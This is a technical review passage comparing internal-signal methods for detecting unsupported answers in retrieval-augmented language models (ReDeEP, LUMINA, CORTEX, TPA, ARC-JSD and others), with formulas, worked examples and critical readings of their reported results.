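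A fact-checking experiment shows that both sides can be right about the same system. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter model check 293 claims twice. It first searched small stores containing only evidence that annotators had selected, and then the full sources, which included about 20 million Wikipedia passages.

With the small stores, a single search retrieved complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still replied "not enough information" to 34 claims that the evidence settled, and in 33 of these cases the complete evidence was in the model's input. The model itself abstained in 15 of these 33 cases. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict that automatic validation rules overturned. The model correctly rejected one claim about Labor Day in its written reasoning but entered "supported"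 as its verdict. The rules found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", an error that does not fit a simple division between retrieval and generation.

With the full sources, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate searching did not recover the loss. Complete evidence reached the model less often, which suggests a retrieval failure, but on the Wikipedia claims the loss came from those whose correct verdict was "not enough information". The larger collection may have supplied more distractors, which led the model to give a verdict when it should have abstained.

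Studies also use different rules for deciding what caused an error. Suppose a question needs four sentences from one document, and the model answers incorrectly after receiving only three of them, without the one that contains the final answer. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a diagnostic tool, checks retrieval first and counts it as successful if it finds at least 70% of the needed sentences, so retrieval would pass in this case. The other studies would classify the error differently.

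| Study | What its rule examines | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *RAGExplorer* | At least 70% of the needed sentences retrieved | Generation error |
| *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Text with the answer missing from the final input | Packing error |
| Joren and colleagues | Whether a definite answer follows from the documents | Insufficient documents |
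| Elchafei and colleagues | Missing part refused in strict mode but answered correctly from memory | Evidence overridden |

Even the records a system keeps can affect how its errors are classified. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) describes a system that keeps a register of the facts it still needs. If the system prematurely marks a fact as found, the register shows the mistake, and the researchers count it as a reasoning error. The comparison system has no register, so when it answers too early from incomplete evidence, they generally attribute the error to the missing passage.

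## Internal measures of reliance on documents and on stored knowledge

Much of the dispute about where errors arise comes from inferring the cause from the finished answer. Some researchers instead measure what happens inside the model as it writes. They hypothesize that unsupported answers arise when a model relies too much on stored knowledge and too little on the documents. If so, when a model writes that the Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall although the page gives 330, the number should have been influenced little by the page and heavily by the parts of the model that hold stored knowledge.

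The hypothesis fits cases where a model overrides a document or fills a gap from memory. It fits misreading less well, because a model that reports the height of a tower's second floor as the height of the whole tower has still taken the number from the document. Researchers also cannot observe reliance directly, so each method computes a proxy for it, and each proxy requires evidence that it tracks reliance.

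### How ReDeEP scores an answer

ReDeEP, the detector built by Sun and colleagues, calculates two scores for each token of an answer. The *external context score* represents use of the documents. For one attention head and one answer token, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the 10% of document tokens to which the head gives the most weight.
2. Average the final-layer hidden states of those tokens to get a single list of numbers, e.
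3. Compare e with x, the final-layer hidden state of the answer token, by cosine similarity.

external context score = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

The result is close to 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When the model writes "330" and the head attends to "330 metres" on the page, the score should be high. It may also be fairly high when the model writes "324", because both numbers are heights in the same kind of sentence, so a high score does not show that the answer agrees with the page.

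The *parametric knowledge score* represents use of stored knowledge. Sun and colleagues apply the logit lens just before and just after a feed-forward layer. This gives two provisional distributions over the next token, p and q, and the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

parametric knowledge score = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Suppose "330" has a probability of 0.6 and "324" has 0.4 before the layer, and the layer changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. The score is then 0.09. It would be 0 if the layer changed nothing, and it cannot exceed 0.69. A layer that made the reverse change, towards the figure in the documents, would get the same score because the formula is symmetric in p and q. The score therefore measures how much a layer changes the prediction, whether or not the change contradicts the documents.

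ReDeEP then adds up the scores over selected layers and heads, takes a weighted difference, and averages it over the answer:

risk = average over tokens of [α × (sum of parametric knowledge scores) − β × (sum of external context scores)]

A second version of ReDeEP works on chunks of text. For each chunk of the answer, it uses attention weights to select one chunk of the documents, then uses a separate embedding model to measure how similar the two are. This is much closer than the first version to comparing the answer with the documents directly.

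### Evidence from heads and layers

Sun and colleagues calculated the scores for Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth. In 1,006 of its 1,024 attention heads, the average external context score was higher for supported answers than for unsupported ones. In the later feed-forward layers, the average parametric knowledge score was higher for unsupported answers. Both differences are in the hypothesized direction.

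Every head's score uses the same hidden state for the answer token, so the results from the 1,006 heads are not independent evidence. The answers also come from three tasks with very different rates of unsupported answers. The business descriptions have the highest rate and are based on structured records instead of ordinary prose, a difference that could affect the scores by itself.

To test for causation, Sun and colleagues substituted random noise for the attention scores of 32 heads that tend to copy text. Separately, they multiplied the output of five feed-forward layers by ten. For comparison, they did the same to nearby heads and layers that seemed less relevant. They then measured how much each change lowered the probability the model assigned to answers that the documents supported. Changing the copying heads and the chosen layers lowered it considerably more than changing their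 neighbours.

This is good evidence that these components help the model produce supported answers. It is weaker evidence about ordinary errors, because a tenfold increase is far outside a layer's normal range and the experiment measured only the probability of existing answers, not whether the model wrote more unsupported ones.

In another check, they identified the passage that received the most attention for each unsupported answer and had GPT-4o judge whether it contained the information that exposed the error. It did in 77.5% of cases. The model usually attended to the right passage but failed to use the information in it, so a detector that measured only where attention goes would miss most of these failures.

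### How well ReDeEP predicts unsupported answers

The table gives AUROC on RAGTruth for the version of ReDeEP that scores individual tokens.

| Model | Parametric score only | External score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The version that scores chunks has AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.82. Perplexity reached only 0.51 on Llama-2-7B's answers, so the internal scores contain information that this measure of confidence lacks. But these results pool all three tasks, and a predictor that uses only the answer's task has an AUROC of 0.68 on Llama-2-7B, just 0.05 to 0.07 below ReDeEP's.

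The external context score accounts for most of the predictive performance in the table. Adding the parametric knowledge score raises the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02, but by 0.04 to 0.10 in the version that scores chunks. If excessive use of stored knowledge were a major separate cause of errors, and the score measured it well, the gain should be larger in both versions.

ReDeEP also needs tuning for each model and dataset. On RAGTruth, the best settings for scoring tokens used one head and 10 layers in Llama-2-7B, but three heads and 30 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B. On Dolly (AC), the best settings for Llama-3-8B used one head and one layer. The selected parts therefore seem unlikely to correspond to a fixed mechanism, and a builder would need labelled answers to repeat the selection for each new model or dataset.

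### How LUMINA measures reliance

LUMINA, a method by Yeh and colleagues, avoids choosing particular heads and layers. It measures the model's use of the documents by running the model twice over the same question and answer, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, such as the documents for a different question. If the model relies on the retrieved documents, it should predict different tokens in the two runs.

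The measure of this difference, called maximum mean discrepancy, gives less weight to a switch between tokens with similar meanings. Let P be the model's distribution over the next token with the retrieved documents and Q the distribution with random ones:

E = Σ P(u)P(v)k(u,v) + Σ Q(u)Q(v)k(u,v) − 2 Σ P(u)Q(v)k(u,v)

k(u,v) = ½ (1 + cosine similarity of the embeddings of u and v)

Each sum covers all pairs of tokens u and v, though in practice Yeh and colleagues use only the 100 most likely tokens. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and the first has a probability of 0.9 with the retrieved documents and 0.2 with random ones. The formula then reduces to (0.9 − 0.2)² × (1 − s), where s is the cosine similarity of the two words. E is 0.39 if s is 0.2, but only 0.10 if s is 0.8. The lower value is reasonable for a change from "tall" to "high", because the two words mean nearly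 the same thing. However, two numbers such as 330 and 324 probably also have similar embeddings, so E may stay low even when the documents determine which one the model writes.

LUMINA measures use of stored knowledge by how late in the layers the prediction settles. It takes the token that the last layer ranks highest and uses the logit lens to find that token's probability at every earlier layer. The shortfall at a layer is the fraction of the token's final probability that is still missing there, or 0 if the probability already equals or exceeds its final value.

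I = Σ (l × shortfall at layer l) / Σ (l / entropy at layer l)

Both sums cover every layer l except the last. For example, a model might have four layers, a final probability of 0.8 for "330", and an entropy of 1 at each layer. If the provisional probabilities at the first three layers are 0, 0.2 and 0.8, the shortfalls are 1, 0.75 and 0, and I = (1 + 1.5 + 0)/6 = 0.42. If the probabilities are instead 0, 0 and 0.2, the prediction settles later and I rises to 0.88. A further adjustment lowers I when the model writes a token other than the most likely one.

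Yeh and colleagues interpret late settling as a sign that the model is adding stored knowledge. The formula also depends on uncertainty, since doubling the entropy at every layer doubles I. Entropy alone predicted hallucination almost as well as the complete measure for Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.86. For Mistral-7B, using entropy alone lowered the AUROC more, from 0.77 to 0.67.

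The risk score for a token is a weighted difference:

H = λI − (1 − λ)E

With λ = 0.5, a token with I = 0.8 and E = 0.1 has a risk of 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. A token with I = 0.3 and E = 0.6 has a risk of 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15. An answer's score is the average risk of its tokens, so an answer made of these two would score 0.10.

Averaging can hide a short error in a long answer. If 97 tokens score −0.15 and three score 0.35, the answer scores −0.135, barely above the −0.15 of an answer with no risky tokens. In RAGTruth, one unsupported span is enough for an answer to be labeled unsupported. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 sort 50 of the unsupported answers that LUMINA missed. GPT-5 classified 64% of them as summaries that scored low because most of their text came from the documents.

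### LUMINA's results

The table compares LUMINA's AUROC with ReDeEP's and with length-normalised entropy, all as measured by Yeh and colleagues.

| Dataset and model | Entropy | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-7B | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
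| HalluRAG, Llama-2-13B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

LUMINA did best in six of the seven comparisons without any training on labelled answers. It takes less than a second per answer on a modern graphics processor. Changing the random documents made almost no difference to the results.

The precision and recall figures published in HalluRAG imply that each model was tested on only 79 answers, of which between 10 and 20 counted as hallucinated. For Llama-2-7B, the AUROC has a margin of error of nearly 0.1 with a sample this small, so the lead of 0.01 over entropy is too small to show a real difference.

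HalluRAG's labels may also make the task easier. Yeh and colleagues used only the questions that came with the right passage, and replies to these count as hallucinated if they give no clear answer. A model about to write "I cannot answer" would probably write much the same with random documents, so E would be low and the risk score high. Part of LUMINA's success on HalluRAG may therefore come from detecting unnecessary refusals to answer.

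### Four tests of what LUMINA measures

A score can predict errors without measuring reliance, so Yeh and colleagues derived four predictions that should hold if E measures use of the documents and I measures use of stored knowledge. They tested these predictions on more than 65,000 tokens from four models. The t statistic is the size of a difference divided by its standard error.

| Prediction | t statistic, by model |
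|---|---|
| E is higher for answers written with the retrieved documents than for answers written without them | 73 to 94 |
| E is higher for summaries than for answers to questions | 6 to 28 |
| I is higher without the documents than with them | 91 to 109 |
| I is higher for business descriptions than for summaries | 8 to 16 |

All four predictions held for every model. The statistics are too large, however, because tokens from one answer are not independent. They share a subject, a set of documents and everything the model has already written. If an answer has n tokens and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of an average is larger than the usual formula assumes by a factor of

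1 + (n − 1)ρ

For answers of 150 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is about 16, and each t statistic should be about a quarter of its published size. A value of 91 would fall to about 23, which is still highly significant. The lowest value, 6.2, would fall to about 1.6, just short of conventional significance. Nobody has published the actual correlation, so the two comparisons with the documents present and absent are much more reliable than those between tasks.

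Contrary to Yeh and colleagues' reasoning, passing all the tests is also not enough to show that a score measures reliance, because other quantities could pass them too. Soudani and colleagues found that documents generally make a model more certain of its answer, so a plain measure of uncertainty should also be higher without documents. Since I contains an entropy term, it could pass that test for the same reason. A more demanding test would compare answers that are equally certain but differ in where their content came from.

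### Scoring one model's answers with another

ReDeEP and LUMINA need access to a model's hidden states, which companies do not provide for most commercial models. Researchers can instead feed the question, the documents and the finished answer to an open model and take the measurements there. Yeh and colleagues had six open models score RAGTruth answers written by seven models, including GPT-4. Four models were in both groups, but the scorer did not have to be the model that wrote the answer. Llama-2-7B, for example, scored Llama-3-8B's answers at least about as well as Llama-3-8B did.

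Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, extended this approach by calculating ReDeEP's two scores across all the heads and layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone. This gives 476 numbers for each sentence of an answer. They trained a conventional classifier on answers that Qwen3-0.6B had written to questions about company financial reports. The classifier flags an answer if it flags any sentence in it. The table shows its results on answers from GPT-4.1 mini.

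| Detector | Unsupported answers caught | Flagged answers that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on Qwen3-0.6B's internal scores | 94.0% | 62.9% |
| RAGAS, a checker using GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5 as a judge | 66.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B as a judge | 31.3% | 78.8% |

The small model performed poorly when asked to judge answers directly, but a classifier using its internal scores caught more unsupported answers than GPT-5 did, with many more false alarms. On F1, which combines precision and recall, the classifier scored 75.4% and GPT-5 76.9%. The labels also came from software. Tan and colleagues kept an answer only if at least one of two language-model judges agreed with an automatic detector, which probably removed many of the difficult cases.

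One of ReDeEP's findings did not replicate in Qwen3-0.6B. The heads whose scores differed most between supported and unsupported answers were not especially likely to be copying heads. The calculation also took 42 seconds per answer, which cancels much of the advantage of a small model.

When one model scores another's answers, the scores measure how the scoring model processes the text, not how much the model that wrote it relied on the documents. Qwen3-0.6B would process a figure the same way whether GPT-4.1 mini copied it from the documents or recalled it. If the scores still detect hallucinations, this suggests that they partly measure how well the answer fits the documents. That is useful for detecting missing support, but it undermines the claim that the scores reveal the cause of an error.

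Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, designed their method for this setting from the start. An open model reads the answer once with the documents and once without them. For each answer token i, the software subtracts one final-layer hidden state from the other:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ with documents − hᵢ without documents

A token that comes from the documents should show a larger or more consistent change than an invented one. But the documents can also influence a token through earlier parts of the answer. Suppose an answer says a tower is 330 metres tall and repeats the figure at the end. The second "330" is easy to predict from the first, with or without the documents, so it can look unsupported even though it is correct. LUMINA has the same problem because it also keeps the preceding answer in place when it swaps the documents.

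Furumai and colleagues therefore calculate how much of the change could have come through earlier tokens, using the attention weights a:

cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σ aᵢⱼ Δhⱼ, summed over earlier answer tokens j

A small neural network estimates each token's risk from Δhᵢ and cᵢ. A smoothing step then makes neighbouring tokens more likely to receive the same label, because human annotators mark continuous spans. The whole answer gets the score of its riskiest token, so a long supported passage does not dilute a short error as it does in LUMINA.

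CORTEX located unsupported tokens better than five other detectors with each of the three open models used for scoring. The comparison on RAGTruth used only answers to questions, so a detector could not gain by recognising the task. Unlike LUMINA, CORTEX needs training, and for this test it was trained on 4,530 answers with human-labelled spans.

A builder who can run a second model could also have it judge the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared popular detectors on sets of retrieval-augmented answers, including a new set with documents of up to 94,000 characters. A basic language-model judge was competitive with the specialised methods, and all of them left considerable room for improvement. Internal scores are therefore worth their extra complexity only if they offer some advantage over a judge, for example if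 they need less computation or catch errors that it misses.

### Separate directions for stored and retrieved knowledge

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, tested the hypothesis without using either of ReDeEP's scores. They looked for two directions in a model's hidden states, one for stored knowledge and one for knowledge from the documents. To find these directions, they gave the model the same question and text with instructions to follow only the text, to follow only what it already knew, or to use both. They then searched for directions along which replacing part of the hidden state would switch the answer from one source to the other.

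Earlier researchers had used a single direction, with stored knowledge at one end and the documents at the other. That forces the two to compete, and cannot represent a case in which both support the same answer. With two directions at right angles, u_c for the documents and u_p for stored knowledge, any hidden state h splits into three parts:

h = (the rest) + (u_c · h) u_c + (u_p · h) u_p

The share of stored knowledge is the size of u_p · h divided by the combined size of both products. In Llama-3.1-8B on RAGTruth, this share averaged 0.54 for unsupported answers and 0.51 for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but so small that the share would probably be a weak predictor by itself.

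Islam and colleagues got clearer results when they used the same directions to change the model's behaviour. They set the stored-knowledge part of the hidden state to 2.1, close to its average in supported answers, and the document part to 1.94. They then had the model regenerate 450 answers, which a larger Llama model judged.

| Change to the hidden states | Hallucinated answers out of 450 |
|---|---|
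| None | 243 |
| Document part set to 1.94 | 221 |
| Stored-knowledge part set to 2.1 | 202 |
| Both | 193 |

Changing both parts cut the number of hallucinated answers by about a fifth, which supports the idea that the balance between the two sources affects hallucination. The effect of changing only the document part is doubtful. Islam and colleagues report a p-value of 0.048 for it, but the test they name gives about 0.15 when applied to the counts in the table.

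More than 40% of the answers were still hallucinated after both changes, so the balance cannot be the whole explanation. Islam and colleagues agree, and cite a method from Sun and colleagues as evidence of other causes. That method strengthens copying heads and weakens feed-forward layers whenever ReDeEP's risk score for a token is high. It reportedly made 172 of 450 answers more truthful and 99, more than a fifth, less truthful. The net gain of 73 is larger than the gain of 50 that Islam and colleagues achieved.

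Islam and colleagues also found that the model tended to rely on stored knowledge when that knowledge agreed with the text. Heavy use of stored knowledge therefore does not by itself indicate an error. For example, if the model has stored the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres and the text gives the same figure, it may draw on both.

### Correct citations with strong use of stored knowledge

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, challenge the hypothesis more directly. They studied long reports in which each sentence cites one of up to 15 documents, and tried to predict which citations were wrong. At the token for the document's number, such as the "2" in "[Source: 2]", they took four measurements:

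- *contextual alignment*, which resembles ReDeEP's external context score;
- *attention sink use*, the share of attention that goes to the very first token of the input, which may help a model combine information;
- *parametric force*, the size of the change that a feed-forward layer makes to the hidden state;
- *pathway alignment*, the cosine similarity between the changes made by the attention heads and by the feed-forward layer.

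ReDeEP's hypothesis would predict greater parametric force for wrong citations. Dassen and colleagues found greater force for correct ones in both models they tested, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that stored knowledge can help a model confirm what it reads, provided that the feed-forward layers work in coordination with attention. In the smaller model, the changes made by attention and by the feed-forward layers pointed in more similar directions when the citation was correct. In the larger model, the pattern depended on the classifier, and it was reversed with the best one.

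With logistic regression, the four measurements predicted wrong citations with an AUROC of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.74 for the larger one. The AUROC of ReDeEP's scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model and classifier. Perplexity, which needs no classifier, had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.67 for the two models. Scores that work moderately well on RAGTruth can evidently lose most of their predictive value on a related task.

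Dassen and colleagues blame this partly on the design of ReDeEP. They argue that the logit lens is unreliable, which is a reasonable concern about middle layers. They also say that the external context score covers the entire prompt, including the instructions, but Sun and colleagues define it using only tokens from the documents.

The results contradict ReDeEP less than they seem to. Parametric force measures how much a layer changes the hidden state, while ReDeEP measures how much the layer changes the predicted word, and a layer can change one a lot without changing the other much. It is also unclear what stored knowledge could contribute to a citation number. Training might teach a model that a dose is 100 mg, but not that this fact appears in the second document of a particular prompt. A large change in the hidden state at the citation number may reflect some other computation.

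The outcome is also different, because a sentence with the wrong citation can be misleading yet still have support in another retrieved document. The samples were small, with 93 wrong citations from one model and 107 from the other, and a language model did the labelling. The study gives good reason not to treat all activity in feed-forward layers as a warning sign, but the proposed role of coordination needs a larger test.

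Systems that retrieve facts from a database give another reason for caution about simple measures of attention. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) gave models short facts about films, such as a title and its release year. They measured how strongly attention concentrated on the facts linking the question to the answer, and how closely the model's hidden states resembled the retrieved facts.

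Answers were wrong most often, in 22.2% of cases, when attention was spread widely and the hidden states did not resemble the facts. When attention was spread just as widely but the hidden states resembled the facts more closely, 5.0% of answers were wrong. The spread of attention alone barely predicted wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.55. Combining it with the resemblance measure gave an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.67.

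Adding simple features of the answer, such as its length and number of commas, raised the AUROC to between 0.83 and 0.85. The prompt asked for a list, so these features may partly reflect how many items the model gave. Still, they added far more than the internal measures had, so it is important to know how well a detector could do from the answer text alone. Both internal measures use the correct answer to find the relevant facts, so a live system could not compute them in this form.

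### When the documents are wrong or incomplete

Sun and colleagues limit their method to cases where the documents are accurate and relevant. Yeh and colleagues assume that the documents are also sufficient. Under those conditions, heavy reliance on the documents is a good sign. These conditions often do not hold in a working system, and when they don't, the same internal scores can mean something else. The table shows the scores expected under the hypothesis, not measured scores, for questions about the Eiffel Tower's height.

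| Retrieved page | Answer | Expected risk score | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 330 m | 324 m, from memory | High | Unsupported and incorrect |
| Gives 324 m (page from 2019) | 324 m, from the page | Low | Supported but incorrect |
| Gives 330 m, and 116 m for the second floor | 116 m, from the page | Low | Unsupported and incorrect |
| Gives only ticket prices | 330 m, from memory | High | Unsupported but correct |
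| Gives only ticket prices | The model declines to answer | High | No fault |

An answer with a low score can therefore still repeat an error from a false document. When the models in Setiawan's tests repeated a planted error, their answers followed the misleading passage closely, so a measure of reliance should rate those answers as safe.

The case in the last row of the table occurs in practice. Yeh and colleagues examined supported answers that LUMINA had wrongly flagged and found that many came with documents that were irrelevant or too vague to settle the question. In these cases, the model had either said it could not answer or filled in details from its own knowledge. GPT-5 attributed 24% of a sample of 50 false alarms to poor documents and 32% to wrong labels in RAGTruth.

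Yeh and colleagues also tested LUMINA on documents with up to 30% of their sentences randomly deleted. The results stayed fairly stable for three of the four models, but the AUPRC for Llama-2-13B fell by more than 0.1. The models had written their answers from the complete documents, before the deletions. The test therefore shows that LUMINA can tolerate missing text when scoring an existing answer, but it does not show how LUMINA performs when a model writes from incomplete documents, which is when unsupported answers are most likely.

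A system could partly address this problem by first checking whether the documents are sufficient and using a measure of reliance only if they are. This would exclude cases where the documents contain only ticket prices, but not cases where a page is outdated or misread.

Dividing influence between the documents and stored knowledge also leaves out the rest of the prompt. If the words "Eiffel Tower" in an answer come from the question, swapping the documents would hardly change the model's prediction of those words, so E would be low even though nothing is wrong. A newer method separates the question from the documents by attributing each token of the answer to seven sources.

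## Internal signals that separate the question from the documents

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TPA*, first posted as SPAD, that ReDeEP's two scores leave out parts of the model that also affect its output. Their method, token probability attribution (TPA), divides the probability of each answer token among seven sources. Four are parts of the text: the question, the documents, the earlier part of the answer, and the token the model has just written. The other three are parts of the model: the feed-forward layers; the final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state just before the model converts it into probabilities; and the initial embedding, the list of numbers that represents the latest token before the first layer.

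### How TPA divides a probability

Suppose the model has written "The tower is" and is about to write "330". Lu and colleagues take the hidden state before and after each component and use a version of the logit lens to get a provisional probability for "330". A component's share is the change it makes:

share = probability after the component − probability before it

The share is negative if the component makes the token less likely. Each share is measured from the probability after the previous component, so the intermediate values cancel and the shares add up exactly to the final probability.

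Attention needs further division because its heads draw on all four parts of the text. Lu and colleagues first split each layer's attention share among the heads:

share of head h = attention share × e^(z_h) / Σ e^(z_j)

Here z_h is the amount head h adds to the raw score of "330", and the sum covers all heads in the layer. The method then divides each head's share among the question, the documents, the earlier answer and the latest token, in proportion to the head's attention weight on each.

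In a toy model with one layer and two heads, the provisional probability of "330" is 0.01 at the start, 0.41 after attention, 0.61 after the feed-forward layer and 0.70 after the final normalisation. Attention therefore contributes 0.40. If the heads add 1.1 and 0 to the raw score, about 0.30 of that contribution is assigned to the first head and 0.10 to the second. The first head gives 80% of its attention to the documents and the second gives 10%, so the documents' share is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.25. The heads give 10% and 50% of their attention to the question, so its share is 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.08.

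The table extends this invented example to a whole sentence.

| Token | Part of speech | Question | Documents | Feed-forward | Other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | Determiner | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| tower | Noun | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| is | Auxiliary | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 330 | Number | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| metres | Noun | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
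| tall | Adjective | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

A high feed-forward share is normal for "is", which the grammar nearly determines, but would be suspicious for a number. Averaging over the whole sentence would hide this difference, so Lu and colleagues average each source's shares within each part of speech. In the table, the two nouns average 0.22 for the question and 0.20 for the documents. Seven sources and 18 parts of speech give 126 numbers per answer, which decision-tree classifiers trained on labelled answers turn into a risk score.

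### How well TPA predicts unsupported answers

Lu and colleagues tested TPA on RAGTruth with answers from five models. The table compares it with ReDeEP and with NoVo, a detector based on the size of the attention heads' outputs.

| Model | ReDeEP, AUROC | NoVo, AUROC | TPA, AUROC | NoVo, F1 | TPA, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
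| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

F1 depends on how common unsupported answers are. If half of a model's answers are unsupported, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.67, so 0.72 is a small improvement. The labels for Qwen3-8B came from Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with human annotators on 82% of a separate set of 450 answers.

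On Dolly (AC), with 100 answers per model, TPA's F1 was 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, 0.81 for Llama-2-13B and 0.75 for Llama-3-8B. ReDeEP scored higher on Llama-2-7B, with 0.78. TPA's AUROCs were 0.71, 0.82 and 0.76, but the published AUROCs for the rival methods can't be used for comparison because they include a negative number, which is impossible.

The RAGTruth results again pool three tasks, so TPA may score well partly by recognising the task. The tasks would be easy to tell apart because a restaurant description uses a different mix of words from an answer to a question, and any part of speech missing from a response gets zeros. The features also contain the model's confidence, since the seven shares of a token add up to its probability. A fairer test of attribution would give the same classifier the undivided token probabilities, grouped by part of speech, and measure how much dividing them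 by source improves its results.

Some ablations provide indirect evidence on this. Removing the final normalisation lowered F1 by 5.8% for Llama-3-8B. Removing core sources, such as the documents or the feed-forward layers, also generally hurt performance, with a 3.0% drop in one case for Llama-2-7B. Removing the latest token's share slightly improved results for Mistral-7B. Grouping by part of speech raised F1 on RAGTruth by 1.8 to 4.6 points compared with plain averages, so most of the predictive value was already in the averages.

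Lu and colleagues also measured which features most influenced the classifiers. The documents' share of nouns dominated for Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, and the documents' share of prepositions ranked highest for Llama-3-8B. The question's share of nouns was among the top predictors for Mistral-7B, the only model for which they single it out. Separating the question from the documents therefore seems useful for some models, but the documents' share has more influence overall.

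A feature can have opposite meanings in models of the same family. A large contribution from the final normalisation to the numbers in an answer predicted hallucination in Llama-2-7B but a supported answer in Llama-2-13B, so a builder would need labelled answers to train a new classifier for each model. Extracting the features took about 20 seconds per answer on a data-centre graphics processor, although processing all the tokens at once would be faster.

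### Why a share does not establish a cause

A source's share of a word's probability does not show that the source caused an error. For example, attention might copy the height from the page in an early layer, but in a form that the logit lens cannot yet decode as "330". If a later feed-forward layer converts it into a form the lens can decode, that layer's share grows, even though the information came from the page. A large feed-forward share can therefore reflect either stored knowledge or ordinary processing of the documents.

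TPA also doesn't fully separate the question from the documents. Lu and colleagues assume that the question comes first, so by the middle layers the hidden states of the document tokens already contain information from the question. Attention to a document token can bring in some of that information, but TPA credits all of it to the documents. The formula for dividing credit among heads can also misassign it, because e^(z_h) is always positive. A head that makes a token less likely still receives a positive share whenever attention as a whole makes the token more likely.

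Even a perfect division of influence between the question and the documents would not detect misreading. If a model gives the height of the tower's second floor, 116, as the height of the whole tower, the documents may correctly be assigned a large share of the influence on "116" even though the answer is wrong. To find out whether a source caused an error, researchers have to change the source and observe whether the answer changes.

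### Removing one sentence at a time

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, make such changes to the documents. Their method, ARC-JSD, keeps the question and the finished answer fixed, deletes one sentence from the documents, and runs the model again to recalculate the probabilities at every answer token. The score of sentence i is the total change, measured with the same Jensen–Shannon divergence that ReDeEP uses:

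score(i) = Σ JSD(P with all sentences, P without sentence i), summed over the answer's tokens

Suppose the model, given the full page, assigns "330" a probability of 0.9 and "324" a probability of 0.1. If deleting the sentence about the tower's height changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence at that token is about 0.40 bits. Deleting a sentence about ticket prices would probably produce a divergence close to zero.

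In one case, Qwen2-1.5B answered "A mosquito has two wings." The token whose probabilities changed most was "two". The method correctly gave its highest score to a sentence that described mosquitoes as having "a pair of wings", even though that sentence does not contain the word "two".

Attention weights show which tokens a head attended to, but Sun and colleagues found that a model can attend to a sentence without using it. Deleting the sentence shows whether it changed the output. Li and colleagues call this *contributive* attribution, as opposed to *corroborative* attribution, which measures whether a sentence supports the answer. The sentence about the second floor would score highly on contributive attribution for the answer of 116 metres because it caused that answer, although it does not support it.

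Li and colleagues checked how often the highest-scoring sentence was one that human annotators had marked as evidence, using English questions from TyDi QA and two multi-hop datasets. ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate on average than earlier methods that need no training. It requires one extra run of the model per context sentence, or about 94 runs for an average MuSiQue question.

Deletion can miss a cause when the documents repeat themselves. If two sentences give the height as 330 metres, deleting either one leaves the other in place, so both may score near zero. Li and colleagues propose marking an answer as "low-evidence" if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. This warning would be appropriate for an answer from memory, but repetition could also trigger it for a well-supported answer with several sources. Li and colleagues suggest the threshold as a practical rule, not a tested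 detector.

Researchers tested whether the internal components identified by ARC-JSD affect errors. On 200 HotpotQA questions, they weakened the five highest-scoring attention heads and feed-forward layers of Qwen2-7B whenever these seemed to push the model away from the answer. The share of answers that contradicted the truth even though the model had the right sentence fell from 13.4% to 8.2%. Weakening random components reduced it only to 12.7%. This is evidence that the identified components contribute to errors, but the difference is only about ten answers.

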